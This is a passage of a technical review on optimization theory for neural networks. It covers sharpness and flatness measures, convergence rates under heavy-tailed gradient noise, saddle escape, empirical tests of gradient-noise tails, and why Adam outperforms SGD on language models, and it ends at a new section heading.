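The standard objection to explanations based on flatness is that rescaling a network's layers can make a minimum sharper without changing the output. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved this for networks with one hidden layer whose nodes output max(z, 0), where z is a node's weighted input. They also proved that the low-loss region around a minimum has infinite volume whenever neither layer's weights are all zero, so measuring volume instead of sharpness does not help. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) adds that each hidden node allows its own rescaling, so some flat directions reflect only how the network is written down, not what it computes.

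This objection doesn't invalidate the derivation of the drift. SGD takes its steps in the actual weights, so the ordinary Hessian is the right one for predicting its motion, as Di Carlo and colleagues argue. The weak point is the inference that a flatter network will do better on new data.

In the earlier model with output xy and target 1, the fit is perfect at x = 2 and y = 0.5, where the curvature is 4.25. Each step of label-noise SGD multiplies x² − y² by exactly 1 − η²g², where g is the error including the label noise. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the difference halves in fewer than about 280 steps, and the weights approach x = y = 1, where the curvature is 2. The noise has lowered the curvature while the model's output has stayed at 1, apart from small fluctuations.

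One reply is to use a measure that rescaling cannot change. *ASAM* (2021) introduced adaptive sharpness, which measures how far the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its size. In the example, changing x and y by small fractions u and v raises the loss by about ½(u + v)², which is the same at every perfect fit. *ASAM* reports that this measure tracks the gap between training and test results better than ordinary sharpness does.

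Later tests were less favorable. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) evaluated several such measures on image and language models, including transformers. The measures correlated poorly with performance on new data and often tracked training settings such as the learning rate instead. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data that differed from the training data.

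Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue in *Hide & Seek* that these measures correct for too few symmetries. The attention layers of a transformer contain pairs of weight matrices that affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one matrix by any invertible h × h matrix can be undone by changing the other. For h = 64, this gives 4,096 directions in weight space that leave the function unchanged. Adaptive sharpness corrects only for simple rescaling. They proposed a measure that treats all equivalent weights as a single point, and found that it correlates strongly with generalization in both vision and language transformers.

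Correcting a sharpness measure for rescaling can also remove the information that distinguishes one minimum from another. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, divide the Hessian by the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly the network's predictions respond to its weights, and take the trace of the result. But their theorem assumes a perfect fit, where the two matrices are equal, so the trace equals the number of weights at every minimum. The differences they measured in small image classifiers must therefore come from imperfect fits or from approximations in computing the trace.

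Even a good measure of flatness may not explain why training works. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes artificial tasks on which both sharp and flat networks generalize perfectly. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer networks trained with methods designed to find flat minima. They proved that in some settings flatness guarantees good generalization. In others, some of the flattest networks generalized poorly, and so did the networks that training found. In a third group, some of the flattest networks also generalized poorly, but training still found ones that generalized well, so something besides flatness must have guided training.

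## The case that noise is mainly a cost

Many engineers and optimization theorists see gradient noise as a drawback they accept because small batches take less computation. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the standard approach as using "inexpensive noisy gradient information" and controlling the noise through the batch size and the learning rate.

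*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports the sources of gradient variance in training a robot controller. The choice of observations caused 42% of the variance, random alterations of those observations 38%, and random numbers that the loss function draws for each observation 21%. Noise dominated the gradient at the batch sizes in use, so the team treated any cut in variance as roughly equivalent to a proportionally larger batch. By that rule, removing the variance from the loss function's random numbers would be equivalent to using a batch about 27% larger.

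### What noise costs in steps

The noise floor of a parabolic valley has a counterpart for almost any smooth loss. Let C be the largest curvature anywhere, G the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and σ²/B the variance of the batch slope. A step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖² on average, but curvature can take back up to ½Cη² times the average squared length of the batch slope, which is ‖∇L‖² + σ²/B. If η is at most 1/C, the average decrease is at least

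½η‖∇L‖² − ½Cη²σ²/B

All the decreases over T steps cannot add up to more than G. Rearranging gives the bound in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026):

average of ‖∇L‖² ≤ 2G/(ηT) + Cησ²/B

The first term fades as training goes on, and the second is the floor.

If G, C, σ² and B all equal 1 and the learning rate is optimal for the length of the run, the bound guarantees a typical slope of ε after 8/ε⁴ steps, compared with 2/ε² steps without noise. For a slope of 0.1, that is 80,000 steps with noise and 200 without. Halving the slope takes 16 times as many steps with noise and 4 times as many without.

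Noisy steps can still take less computation. With a dataset of 50,000 examples, 200 exact steps process 10 million examples, while SGD processes 80,000. By these bounds, exact steps process fewer examples than SGD only for targets below about 0.009.

As in the parabolic valley, a larger batch reduces the number of steps needed but not the number of examples. Raising B from 1 to 200 cuts the 80,000 steps to 400, which still use 80,000 examples. Above B = 200, the best learning rate would exceed 1/C, so extra examples are partly wasted. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) uses a simple two-dimensional loss to show the danger of taking too few steps. With only 10 steps, a run with clean slopes had to make each one long, so the weights oscillated in the steep direction.

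Noise that grows with the slope also slows the descent, because it lowers the largest safe learning rate. *Stochastic versus Deterministic in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) separates this noise from the noise that remains at the minimum and determines how far the weights wander.

Engineers can also reduce noise by predicting the slopes. Pohjankukka and Heikkonen fit a model that predicts the slope on each example, average its predictions over the whole dataset, and use the batch only to correct the errors. If the predictions halve the typical deviation, the variance falls to a quarter, as it would with a batch four times as large. The method improved performance in 71% to 86% of their experiments, on synthetic data and six benchmark datasets. With the optimizer AdamW, it gave better results on new data in roughly half the usual training time, so less noise did not worsen generalization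 on these small problems. Pohjankukka and Heikkonen still accept that noise can help training leave saddles and sharp minima.

### Heavy tails make the price higher

These rates assume that the noise has finite variance. A weaker assumption is that only its p-th moment is finite, for some p between 1 and 2:

E‖g − ∇L‖ᵖ ≤ σᵖ

Noise with a power-law tail of index α satisfies this for every p below α. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, proved that the best general rate for the length of the slope is then

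T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2))

SGD with gradient clipping reaches it, and no algorithm can beat it on every smooth loss.

The exponent combines the number of steps with the number of examples each step needs. Noiseless descent takes about 1/ε² steps to reach a slope of ε, and each step needs a slope estimate accurate to about ε. *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yamada, Sato and Iiduka, 2026) uses a lemma by which averaging b examples reduces the typical error only to about σ/b^((p−1)/p). Each accurate estimate therefore takes about (σ/ε)^(p/(p−1)) examples. Halving ε quadruples the number of steps and multiplies the examples per step by 4 at p = 2 or by 8 at p = 1.5, so the total grows 16-fold or 32-fold. A method that takes many small steps instead of a few accurate ones needs the same total number of examples.

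If the noise has infinite variance, a single step of plain SGD makes the average loss infinite, even on the parabola ½x², and no learning rate fixed in advance can prevent this. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues concluded that SGD does not converge under such noise.

Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2025), in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, call this example "fairly artificial". Plain SGD does converge if one averages the p-th power of the slope instead of its square. On convex losses, which have no separate valleys, it matches the best possible rate, under the stronger assumption that the whole batch slope has a finite p-th moment. On general smooth losses, it is slower than the best possible rate under any non-increasing learning-rate schedule fixed in advance. The table gives the increase in steps needed to halve the slope at these rates.

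| p | Clipped or normalized SGD | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 64 times |
| 1.2 | 256 times | 4,096 times |

Plain SGD is also less reliable than normalized methods. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of steps it needs, and at p = 1.5 that bound grows 100-fold when the allowed chance of a failed run drops from 10% to 1%. For normalized methods, the number of steps grows only as a power of the logarithm of the inverse of that chance.

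Momentum alone does not restore the best rate. Yamada and colleagues prove that SGD with momentum converges at a rate that again means 64 times as many steps at p = 1.5. Their theorem requires the loss to grow no faster than the p-th power of the distance, so when p is below 2 it does not cover a loss that is quadratic everywhere.

### Limiting the length of each step

In plain SGD, one bad batch can move the weights any distance. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 1, a noise value of 1,000 moves the weight 100 away from the minimum, and descent needs 66 steps to bring it back to within 0.1 of the minimum. Clipping the slope at 10 reduces the move to 1 and the return to 22 steps. Wang and colleagues studied clipping as a way to select wide minima, but here it is used to limit the damage from noise.

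Clipping makes infinite variance finite but adds a small systematic error. If the true slope is near zero and the threshold is τ, the clipped slope has a variance of at most τ^(2−p)σᵖ and an average error of at most σᵖ/τ^(p−1). For p = 1.5 and σ = 1, a threshold of 100 limits the variance to 10 and the average error to 0.1, while a threshold of 10,000 limits them to 100 and 0.01. More accurate training therefore needs a higher threshold to reduce the error and more averaging to offset the added variance. *Convergence Analysis of Randomized Subspace Normalized SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) points out that the proofs often rely on carefully tuned thresholds and on knowing the moments of the noise, which engineers rarely know.

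Normalization avoids the clipping threshold by dividing the gradient by its norm, so every step has length η. *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) proves that this method achieves the best convergence rate without clipping, and that it converges even when p is unknown.

Averaging must come before normalization, however. Suppose the slope is −1 in nine batches out of ten and 19 in the tenth. The true slope is +1, so the weight should decrease. Normalizing each batch separately increases the weight nine times for every time it decreases it. Clipping at any threshold below 9 also moves the weight in the wrong direction on average. But the average over 20 batches is positive 61% of the time and negative only 12%. Momentum provides such an average, and the normalized methods with the best guarantees use it.

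Sign-based optimizers apply the same idea to each weight separately. SignSGD and Lion move every weight by a fixed amount, in a direction set by the sign of its averaged slope. Muon works on whole weight matrices. The averaged slope of a matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and Muon sets all these strengths to 1. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) proves that SignSGD, Lion, Muon and a variant of Muon all converge at the best general rate. Its theorems also allow the noise to grow with the slope, although SignSGD may then need a large batch.

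Two later results concern the size of the matrix. *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (Hübler, Pethick and Sra, 2026) measures the slope by the sum of its singular values, which is stricter than its ordinary length. For a matrix whose shorter side is 10,000 and p = 1.5, the number of examples in Muon's guarantee contains a factor of 10⁴, while the guarantees for ordinary normalized SGD imply a factor of 10¹⁰. These are proven upper limits, so actual training times may differ much less. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) proves that no method using only noisy slopes can improve on Muon's factor when the longer side is large enough. It also shows that if curvature changes smoothly, a modified Muon needs about 23 times as many examples to halve the slope at p = 1.5, rather than 32.

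Larger batches can also help. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with mini-batching and infinite variance* (Głowacki, Kulik and Soulier, 2026) shows that plain SGD can converge even at a constant learning rate if the batch keeps growing. The probability of being further than any given distance from the solution then goes to zero.

How much these remedies matter depends on whether real gradient noise has heavy tails. Adam's advantage over SGD is weak evidence of heavy tails, because the advantage persists without sampling noise, as *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) notes.

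### Landscapes with nothing to escape from

All these theorems guarantee only that training reaches a point with a small gradient, which could be a poor local minimum. Noise is mainly harmful only if gradient descent without it rarely ends at a poor solution.

Some models provably have no poor local minima in which training could get trapped. In the earlier two-weight model, with loss ½(xy − 1)², the slope is zero only at the perfect fits, where xy = 1, and at x = y = 0, which is a saddle. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) lists several larger problems in which every local minimum is global, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix.

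Even these landscapes can have barriers. The perfect fits of the two-weight model form two curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any path between them passes through a point where x = 0 and the loss is ½, but crossing doesn't lower the final loss because both curves fit perfectly. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) prove that the perfect fits of certain linear networks with l layers form 2^(l−1) separate pieces. If the layers have at least two nodes, reordering a solution's nodes, which doesn't change its output, can move it into the same piece as any other solution.

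The evidence from practical networks is mode connectivity, the finding that curved low-loss paths connect separately trained networks. In the two-weight model, the fits (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on the same zero-loss curve, but the loss at the midpoint of the straight line between them is about 300. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) concludes that it is a "misnomer" to call trained solutions local optima. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) presents an algorithm that finds low-loss paths in a wider range of network designs than earlier methods.

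One explanation for why low-loss paths connect trained networks is that the networks have more nodes than they need. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) makes this argument for networks trained with dropout, which switches off random nodes during training. If two networks with one hidden layer each still work with half their nodes, one can fade out the spare half of the first, write the working half of the second into those nodes, and then fade the output from the first network's half to the second's. The output changes linearly during each fade, so a convex loss such as squared error never exceeds the higher of its values at the start and end of that fade.

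The same work notes that its experiments connect only typical solutions found by training, not all minima, and it constructs a network with more nodes than it needs whose minima are not all connected. SGD also produced most of the solutions in these experiments, so their connectedness does not show where noiseless descent would have ended. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that no general theorem rules out bad valleys in deep networks. Zhao and colleagues cite such a proof for certain networks whose first hidden layer has at least one more node than there are training examples, or at least 50,001 nodes for 50,000 images.

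Some small networks provably have bad minima. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied networks that add up the outputs of k nodes, each of the form max(0, w·x). Another network of the same kind generated the targets, so a perfect fit existed. They gave a computer-assisted proof that bad local minima can still occur for every k from 6 to 20. In their experiments, training often ended in one, and did so more often as k increased. Such minima were much rarer when the trained network had a few more nodes than the target network. This supports the optimistic view for large networks, but they observed it in experiments and did not prove it.

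A problem can also be hard without bad minima. Furman and colleagues prove that in their tree tensor networks, every imperfect solution has a path to a better one along which the loss never rises. Gradient descent still cannot learn parity functions. For a parity of n inputs, they find a half-learned saddle where the loss falls no faster than about the (n/2)-th power of the displacement. With 40 inputs and a displacement of 0.1, the loss drops by at most on the order of 10⁻²⁰. Sampling noise does not generally solve this problem, since related hardness results cover small-batch SGD under limits on numerical precision.

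### Saddles, where a little noise helps

Ordinary saddles are the clearest exception to the view that noise only hurts training. Without noise, gradient descent from a random starting point almost always leaves them eventually, but Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) prove in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that it can take exponentially long when there are several in a row.

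Near the first saddle in their construction, the loss has the form −γx₁² + Cx₂². With γ = 1, C = 3 and a learning rate of 1/12, each step multiplies x₁ by 7/6, which carries the weights away from the saddle, and halves x₂. But x₂ must grow for descent to escape the second saddle, and it is tiny by the time descent gets there. At each later saddle, the coordinate that must grow has been shrinking for longer. If every coordinate starts at 0.5 and must reach 1, the first five saddles take 5, 27, 149, 819 and 4,502 steps to escape. In 32-bit arithmetic, the fourth coordinate would round to zero before descent reached the fourth saddle, and descent would never leave that saddle.

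Their construction is a worst case, and its minima lie outside the region where training starts. But the difficulty does not require many dimensions. Zuo (2020) reports a similar result with two weights in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*.

One small random kick whenever the slope becomes tiny removes the delay. The method of Jin and colleagues, perturbed gradient descent, works as follows:

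1. Descend without noise until the slope falls below a threshold.
2. Move the weights to a random point within a small ball around their current position.
3. Descend for a fixed number of steps. If the loss has not dropped by a set amount, stop and return the point from before the kick.

In the example, if a kick sets the escape coordinate to 0.01, the coordinate reaches 1 in 30 steps, however many saddles came before. The points where descent would stay stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a random kick is very unlikely to land in it. With a million weights, the kick's component in the escape direction is typically about a thousandth of the kick's length. That component grows by a factor of 7/6 per step, so it makes up the difference in 45 more steps. This is why the number of steps in their theorem increases only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

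The procedure resembles a round of basin-hopping, but the kick does not have to cross a barrier, because descent amplifies any displacement in a downhill direction. In the example, a kick of length 0.01 raises the loss by at most 0.0003. At a local minimum, descent would undo a kick that small.

Sampling noise does not necessarily have the same effect. Du and colleagues expect ordinary SGD to take exponentially long to escape in the worst case too, unless its noise has a component in every direction. Noise concentrated in the steep directions of the loss may cause little movement in the direction that leads out.

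An engineer could therefore keep the occasional kick and remove the sampling noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, perturbed descent needs about 1/ε² steps to reduce the slope to ε, so halving the target slope takes 4 times as many steps instead of 16. But each step requires computing the slope over the whole dataset, which small batches were meant to avoid.

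## Is gradient noise really heavy-tailed?

The theory of escape by rare large jumps and the slower convergence rates for heavy-tailed noise both apply only if gradient noise occasionally takes extreme values. Researchers have tested whether it does in image classifiers and, more recently, in language models. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because some measured how the noise varies across weights and others how it varies across batches.

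### The first measurements

Şimşekli and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers and several sizes of AlexNet, an early convolutional network for images. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They used plain SGD, usually with batches of 500, and estimated the tail index α every 100 steps.

Gaussian noise would give an index of 2. Late in training, the estimates on CIFAR-10 were 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks, 1.0 to 1.1 for most versions of AlexNet, and even lower for its narrowest versions. On MNIST, the index fell as the networks grew. Changing the batch size hardly affected the index, which Şimşekli and colleagues took as evidence against the common belief that large batches make the noise Gaussian.

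The tail index also changed during training. In a network with nine layers of 512 nodes, it fell quickly over about the first 1,000 steps, while the loss barely moved. When the index reached its lowest value, accuracy suddenly dropped and then recovered. The researchers interpreted this as a jump, but they could not tell whether the weights had landed in a different basin or in a better part of the same one.

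### What the estimator assumes

The estimator relies on a property of α-stable noise: the sum of n independent copies is n^(1/α) times as wide as a single copy. It takes a long list of numbers x, adds them up in groups of n, and compares the sums y with the original numbers:

1/α̂ = (average of ln|y| − average of ln|x|) / ln n

If sums of 100 numbers are typically 10 times as large as single numbers, then 1/α̂ = ln 10/ln 100 = ½, so α̂ = 2. If they are 46 times as large, α̂ = 1.2.

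The estimator was accurate on artificial α-stable data. To apply it to a network, Şimşekli and colleagues split the training data into batches, computed the noise on every weight for each batch, and put all the values in one list. With a million weights and 100 batches, the list has 100 million values, divided into groups of about 10,000. The estimate is a valid tail index only if all these values are independent draws from one α-stable distribution.

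Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, objected that nobody had shown that the noise is α-stable, and that the noise on different weights is not independent and identically distributed. Both objections matter because even purely Gaussian noise can give an estimate of α far below 2.

Suppose the noise on every weight is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for nine weights in ten and 1 for the tenth. If we shuffle the noise values and add them in groups of 100, each group contains about ten values from the noisier weights, and its sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Most single values are far smaller because they come from the less noisy weights. By the logarithmic average in the formula, the sums are about 46 times as large as the single values, so α̂ is about 1.2. Groups of 10,000 would give about 1.5. The estimate also depends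 on the order of the values, and would be 2 if each group contained only values with the same standard deviation.

Correlation has a similar effect. Suppose the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in any two weights in a group has a correlation of 0.2. The sum over a group of 100 then has a variance of 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.2 = 2,080 and a standard deviation of about 46, which again gives an estimate of 1.2. With groups of 10,000, the estimate falls to 1.1.

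These effects also explain why batch size made so little difference. A larger batch shrinks the noise on every weight by the same factor and leaves the correlations unchanged, so both averages in the formula fall by the same amount. Gaussian noise of this kind therefore gives the same estimate at every batch size.

Şimşekli and colleagues also plotted the length of AlexNet's gradient noise vector across many batches and found a much broader spread than for Gaussian random vectors. This comparison depends on how the Gaussian noise is distributed among the weights. If a million weights have independent noise of equal variance, the standard deviation of the length is about 0.07% of its mean. If a single direction dominates, it is about 75%, even though the noise is still Gaussian.

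### Testing the noise from batch to batch

Every 100 steps, Panigrahi and colleagues held the weights fixed, drew 1,000 random batches and measured the noise along 1,000 random directions. Instead of pooling the weights, they tested each direction separately to see whether its 1,000 values could have come from a Gaussian.

For the image classifier ResNet-18, the gradient noise passed tests for Gaussianity throughout training with batches of 4,096. With batches of 256 it passed early in training but not later, and with batches of 32 it never passed. Results for other networks were similar. The tests could detect heavy tails, since they reliably rejected artificial α-stable data with an index between about 0.2 and 1.8.

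The noise at a batch size of 32 is non-Gaussian but probably not α-stable. Averaging α-stable noise leaves α unchanged, so if the noise at 32 were α-stable, the noise at 4,096 would be equally heavy-tailed, but it looked Gaussian.

This test could miss extreme values on a few weights because a random direction sums noise from all the weights. With a million weights, each one typically contributes only about a thousandth of its own noise to the measured value.

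Wu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics*, tested individual weights and also argued that the variance must be finite. The slope for one weight on one example is the product a·δ, where a is the input that the weight multiplies and δ is the sensitivity of the loss to the total input of the node it feeds. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

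E[a²δ²] ≤ √(E[a⁴]·E[δ⁴])

Both factors on the right are finite if the data have a finite fourth moment and the network uses standard activation functions. Image data always have a finite fourth moment, because pixel values have a fixed range.

This rules out infinite variance in the strict sense, but a power law over a limited range could still produce large jumps.

Finite variance also does not make the noise Gaussian at a practical batch size. By the Berry-Esseen theorem, the gap between the distribution of a batch average and a Gaussian is at most a constant times

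E|x|³ / (σ³√B)

where x is the noise from one example and σ its standard deviation. Suppose that only one example in 1,000 affects a certain weight, with a slope of +1 or −1. The ratio E|x|³/σ³ is then about 32. A batch of 64 usually contains no such example, so the weight receives no push in most steps and a comparatively large one occasionally. It would take a batch of 100,000 to bring the whole expression down to 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute the apparent heavy tails to batches that are too small in this sense.

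Their measurements support this for some layers. The table shows the percentage of weights whose noise passed a Gaussian test over 600 batches. Gaussian noise would pass about 95% of the time.

| Network and layer | Batch of 64 | Batch of 512 | Batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first layer | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| AlexNet, fourth layer | 0.8% | 25% | 56% |
| AlexNet, final layer | 6% | 60% | 84% |
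| ResNet-56, a middle layer | 94% | 95% | not tested |
| ResNet-56, final layer | 10% | 76% | not tested |

In most layers of ResNet-56, the noise looked Gaussian even with batches of 64, but in the fourth layer of AlexNet, nearly half the weights still failed the test for Gaussian noise with batches of 2,048. No single description of gradient noise is therefore right for every layer.

The pass rates somewhat overstate how many weights have Gaussian noise. The test counts a weight as Gaussian if its gradient is always zero, which happens when the node it feeds is inactive. Other weights pass only because the sample is too small to show that their noise isn't Gaussian. With 200 batches instead of 600, the pass rate for the fourth layer at a batch size of 2,048 rises from 56% to 74%.

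### Heavy tails across weights or across batches

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, reconciled many of these results by measuring the noise in one network both across weights and across batches. They used LeNet, a small image network with 62,006 weights, and computed the slope for every weight on each of 5,000 batches of 100 photographs, keeping the weights fixed. In the resulting table, each column contains the slopes of all the weights for one batch, and each row contains the slopes of one weight across all the batches.

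In the untrained network, 81.8% of the columns passed a test for a power law and 0.3% passed a test for a Gaussian. None of the rows passed the power-law test, and 66.8% passed the Gaussian test. In a trained network, 69.2% of the columns passed the power-law test and 0% passed the Gaussian test, while 0% of the rows passed the power-law test and 56.6% passed the Gaussian test. For ResNet-18, about 93% of the rows passed the Gaussian test.

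The jump theory requires heavy tails in the rows, because a jump happens when one batch pushes the weights much further than most batches do. Heavy tails in the columns mean only that some weights always receive much more noise than others. In the earlier example with two widths, the noise on a given wide weight has a standard deviation of 1 at every step, so a push beyond 10 occurs about once in 7 × 10²² steps. If the noise were α-stable with α = 1.2 and σ = 1, a push that large would occur in about 3.5% of steps.

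The pattern in the columns follows from the covariance of the noise. Xie and colleagues ranked the directions in weight space by their noise variance and found that the variance falls as a power of the rank. For LeNet the exponent was about 1.3, so the hundredth direction had about 1/400 of the variance of the first. This supports versions of the thermal view in which noise is much stronger in some directions than in others. But in the strongest directions, the covariance sometimes differed from the Hessian by more than a factor of ten. This is a problem for the escape formula of Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, which assumes that the two are proportional near a minimum.

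The evidence on the rows is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each Gaussian test used only 100 randomly chosen values, so about nine samples in ten would miss a push that occurs in one batch out of 1,000. The power-law test for each row used the largest 1,000 of 5,000 values. This top 20% includes ordinary values, so a row could fail even if its top 1% followed a power law. The column test used the largest 1,000 of 62,006 values, or the top 1.6%.

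Noise that fails a Gaussian test does not necessarily have a power-law tail. When Xie and colleagues computed gradients on one MNIST image at a time, only 12.6% of the rows passed the Gaussian test, but fewer than 0.1% passed the power-law test. With batches of 1,000 images, 75.5% passed the Gaussian test.

Together, these tests make it very unlikely that all the weights of an image network share one α-stable distribution with infinite variance. Wang and colleagues found light-tailed noise in their image tasks, which is consistent with this. Rare large pushes on particular weights are still possible, especially with small batches, but nobody has shown that they are large enough to move a network out of a basin.

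### Measurements in language models

In October 2026, Zhang and Lin applied the estimator of Şimşekli and colleagues to a language model with 287 million parameters. They used 8,192 text sequences, divided into 32 batches of 256, and repeated the measurement at eight points in training. They pooled the weights within each matrix but treated the matrices separately.

The model is a transformer, which alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers. In attention layers, each word draws information from others, while feed-forward layers process each word separately. The estimates were near 2 for the attention matrices, slightly lower for the first matrix in each feed-forward layer, and only about 1.18 to 1.27 for the second. The same method gave 1.12 to 1.25 for a small image network trained on CIFAR.

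Correlation alone could explain the low values in the second feed-forward matrix. All the weights that feed one node share the same δ, so their slopes differ only through their inputs a. In this model, the inputs to the second matrix are outputs of the function max(z, 0)², so they are never negative. On any one token (a word or part of a word), the nonzero slopes of the weights that feed one node all have the same sign.

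To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that z is a standard Gaussian, independent for each input and of δ, and that δ averages zero. The correlation between two slopes that share a node is then

(E[a])² / E[a²] = 0.25/1.5 ≈ 0.17

Each node has 3,072 inputs, and the estimator would add the numbers in groups of about 8,000. If the list runs through the weights one node at a time, each group covers fewer than three nodes' worth of weights. Gaussian noise with this correlation would give an estimate of about 1.2, close to the measured values. Inputs to the attention matrices can be positive or negative. That would remove this source of correlation, which is consistent with the estimates near 2. Zhang and Lin did not test this explanation, but they call their figure a "descriptive" estimate for pooled coordinates.

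Their measurement also cannot show how often large pushes occur during training. A push that happens once in 1,000 batches has only about a 3% chance of appearing in a sample of 32.

For a model with 70 million parameters, Hübler and colleagues suggest a tail index of about 1.5. They inferred it from the performance of different optimizers instead of estimating it from the noise, so they did not pool weights. Each optimizer adjusts the singular values of a weight matrix's averaged gradient, and a number r controls how even they become. Setting r = 2 preserves their proportions, while r = ∞ makes them all equal, as Muon does. If the noise has a finite p-th moment, their theory predicts that performance improves until r reaches about p/(p − 1) and may then level off or get worse.

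The table shows part of their results. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the value of p that would follow if performance stopped improving at that r.

| r | Perplexity | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.18 | 2 |
| 3 | 34.51 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 33.54 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 33.02 | 1.14 |
| ∞ | 33.34 | 1 |

Hübler and colleagues judged that performance levels off at r = 3, which gives an index of 1.5. But performance was best at r = 8, and the improvement from r = 3 to r = 8 was more than ten times the standard deviation between runs. The same data could therefore support an index anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.5. The inference also assumes that a worst-case convergence bound predicts how well an optimizer does in practice, and other features of the landscape might favor a large r.

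Neither study settles whether gradient noise in a language model is heavy-tailed from batch to batch. Answering that would require measuring gradients on thousands of batches at fixed weights, with separate tests for individual weights and for the directions that lead out of a basin. Xie and colleagues left large transformers to future work.

### Does heavy-tailed noise explain Adam's advantage?

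Adam usually trains transformers much better than SGD, although the two often perform similarly on image networks. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so one unusually large gradient has less effect than it would in plain SGD.

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, who proved the convergence rates for clipped SGD, proposed that heavy-tailed noise causes the difference. They compared the length of the noise vector across batches, so they did not have to treat the weights as independent copies of one another. The lengths had a heavy-tailed distribution for the language model BERT but not for an image classifier. Yu and colleagues build on this contrast to argue that optimizers such as Lion and Muon do well on language because they limit the effect of extreme slopes.

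In *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap Between SGD and Adam...* (2023), Kunstner and colleagues tested whether sampling noise explains Adam's advantage over SGD. They increased the batch size until each batch was the entire dataset, which eliminates sampling noise. Adam was still better than SGD, and it had gained more from the larger batches. With large batches, Adam behaved much like sign descent with momentum, which moves every weight by the same amount.

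In 2024, Kunstner and colleagues suggested a different cause in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. Word frequencies follow a power law, so rare words together make up a large part of any text. They found that gradient descent reduces the loss on rare words much more slowly than on common ones, while Adam and sign descent are less sensitive to frequency.

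To see why, suppose each word has its own weight, and the slope for that weight is the word's frequency times the weight's distance from its best value. At a given distance, the slope for a word that makes up 1% of the text is 1,000 times as large as for a word that makes up 0.001%, so gradient descent at the same learning rate needs about 1,000 times as many steps to learn the rarer word. Sign descent moves both weights equally fast. The heavy tail here is in the data, and it remains when every batch contains the whole dataset.

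Rare words could also make the noise look heavy-tailed. Most small batches don't contain a given rare word, so some of the weights that handle it get small gradients most of the time and a much larger one when the word appears. Word frequencies could then cause both the heavy-tailed noise and the large gap between Adam and SGD in language models, without the noise causing the gap.

The size of the gap at different batch sizes is further evidence against the noise explanation. If noise caused the gap, SGD should do worst with small batches, where sampling noise is strongest. But *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* reports that SGD can train language models stably with small batches, even without momentum.

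Yu and colleagues cite work by Chezhegov and colleagues showing that Adam, too, can converge poorly under heavy-tailed noise, and that clipping fixes the problem.

A low pooled tail index also does not predict that SGD will fail. On the image network where Zhang and Lin estimated an index of 1.12 to 1.25, SGD with momentum and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, both reached 92.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparison is limited because the researchers clipped the gradients in both cases and changed the optimizer only for the six convolutional layers. Still, the index estimates for this network were well below those for the attention matrices, even though SGD usually struggles on transformers.

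Heavy-tailed noise may add to SGD's difficulties in some training runs, particularly without clipping. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap remains when there is no sampling noise.

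## Do training runs actually move between basins?

Measurements of gradient noise show how strongly each batch pushes a network's weights, but not whether those pushes move it between basins. Researchers have looked for such moves by copying networks partway through training, switching off the noise, and deliberately placing networks in a trap. The results are easy to misread because noise can change which basin a network ends up in without pushing it over a barrier.

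### Copying a network partway through training

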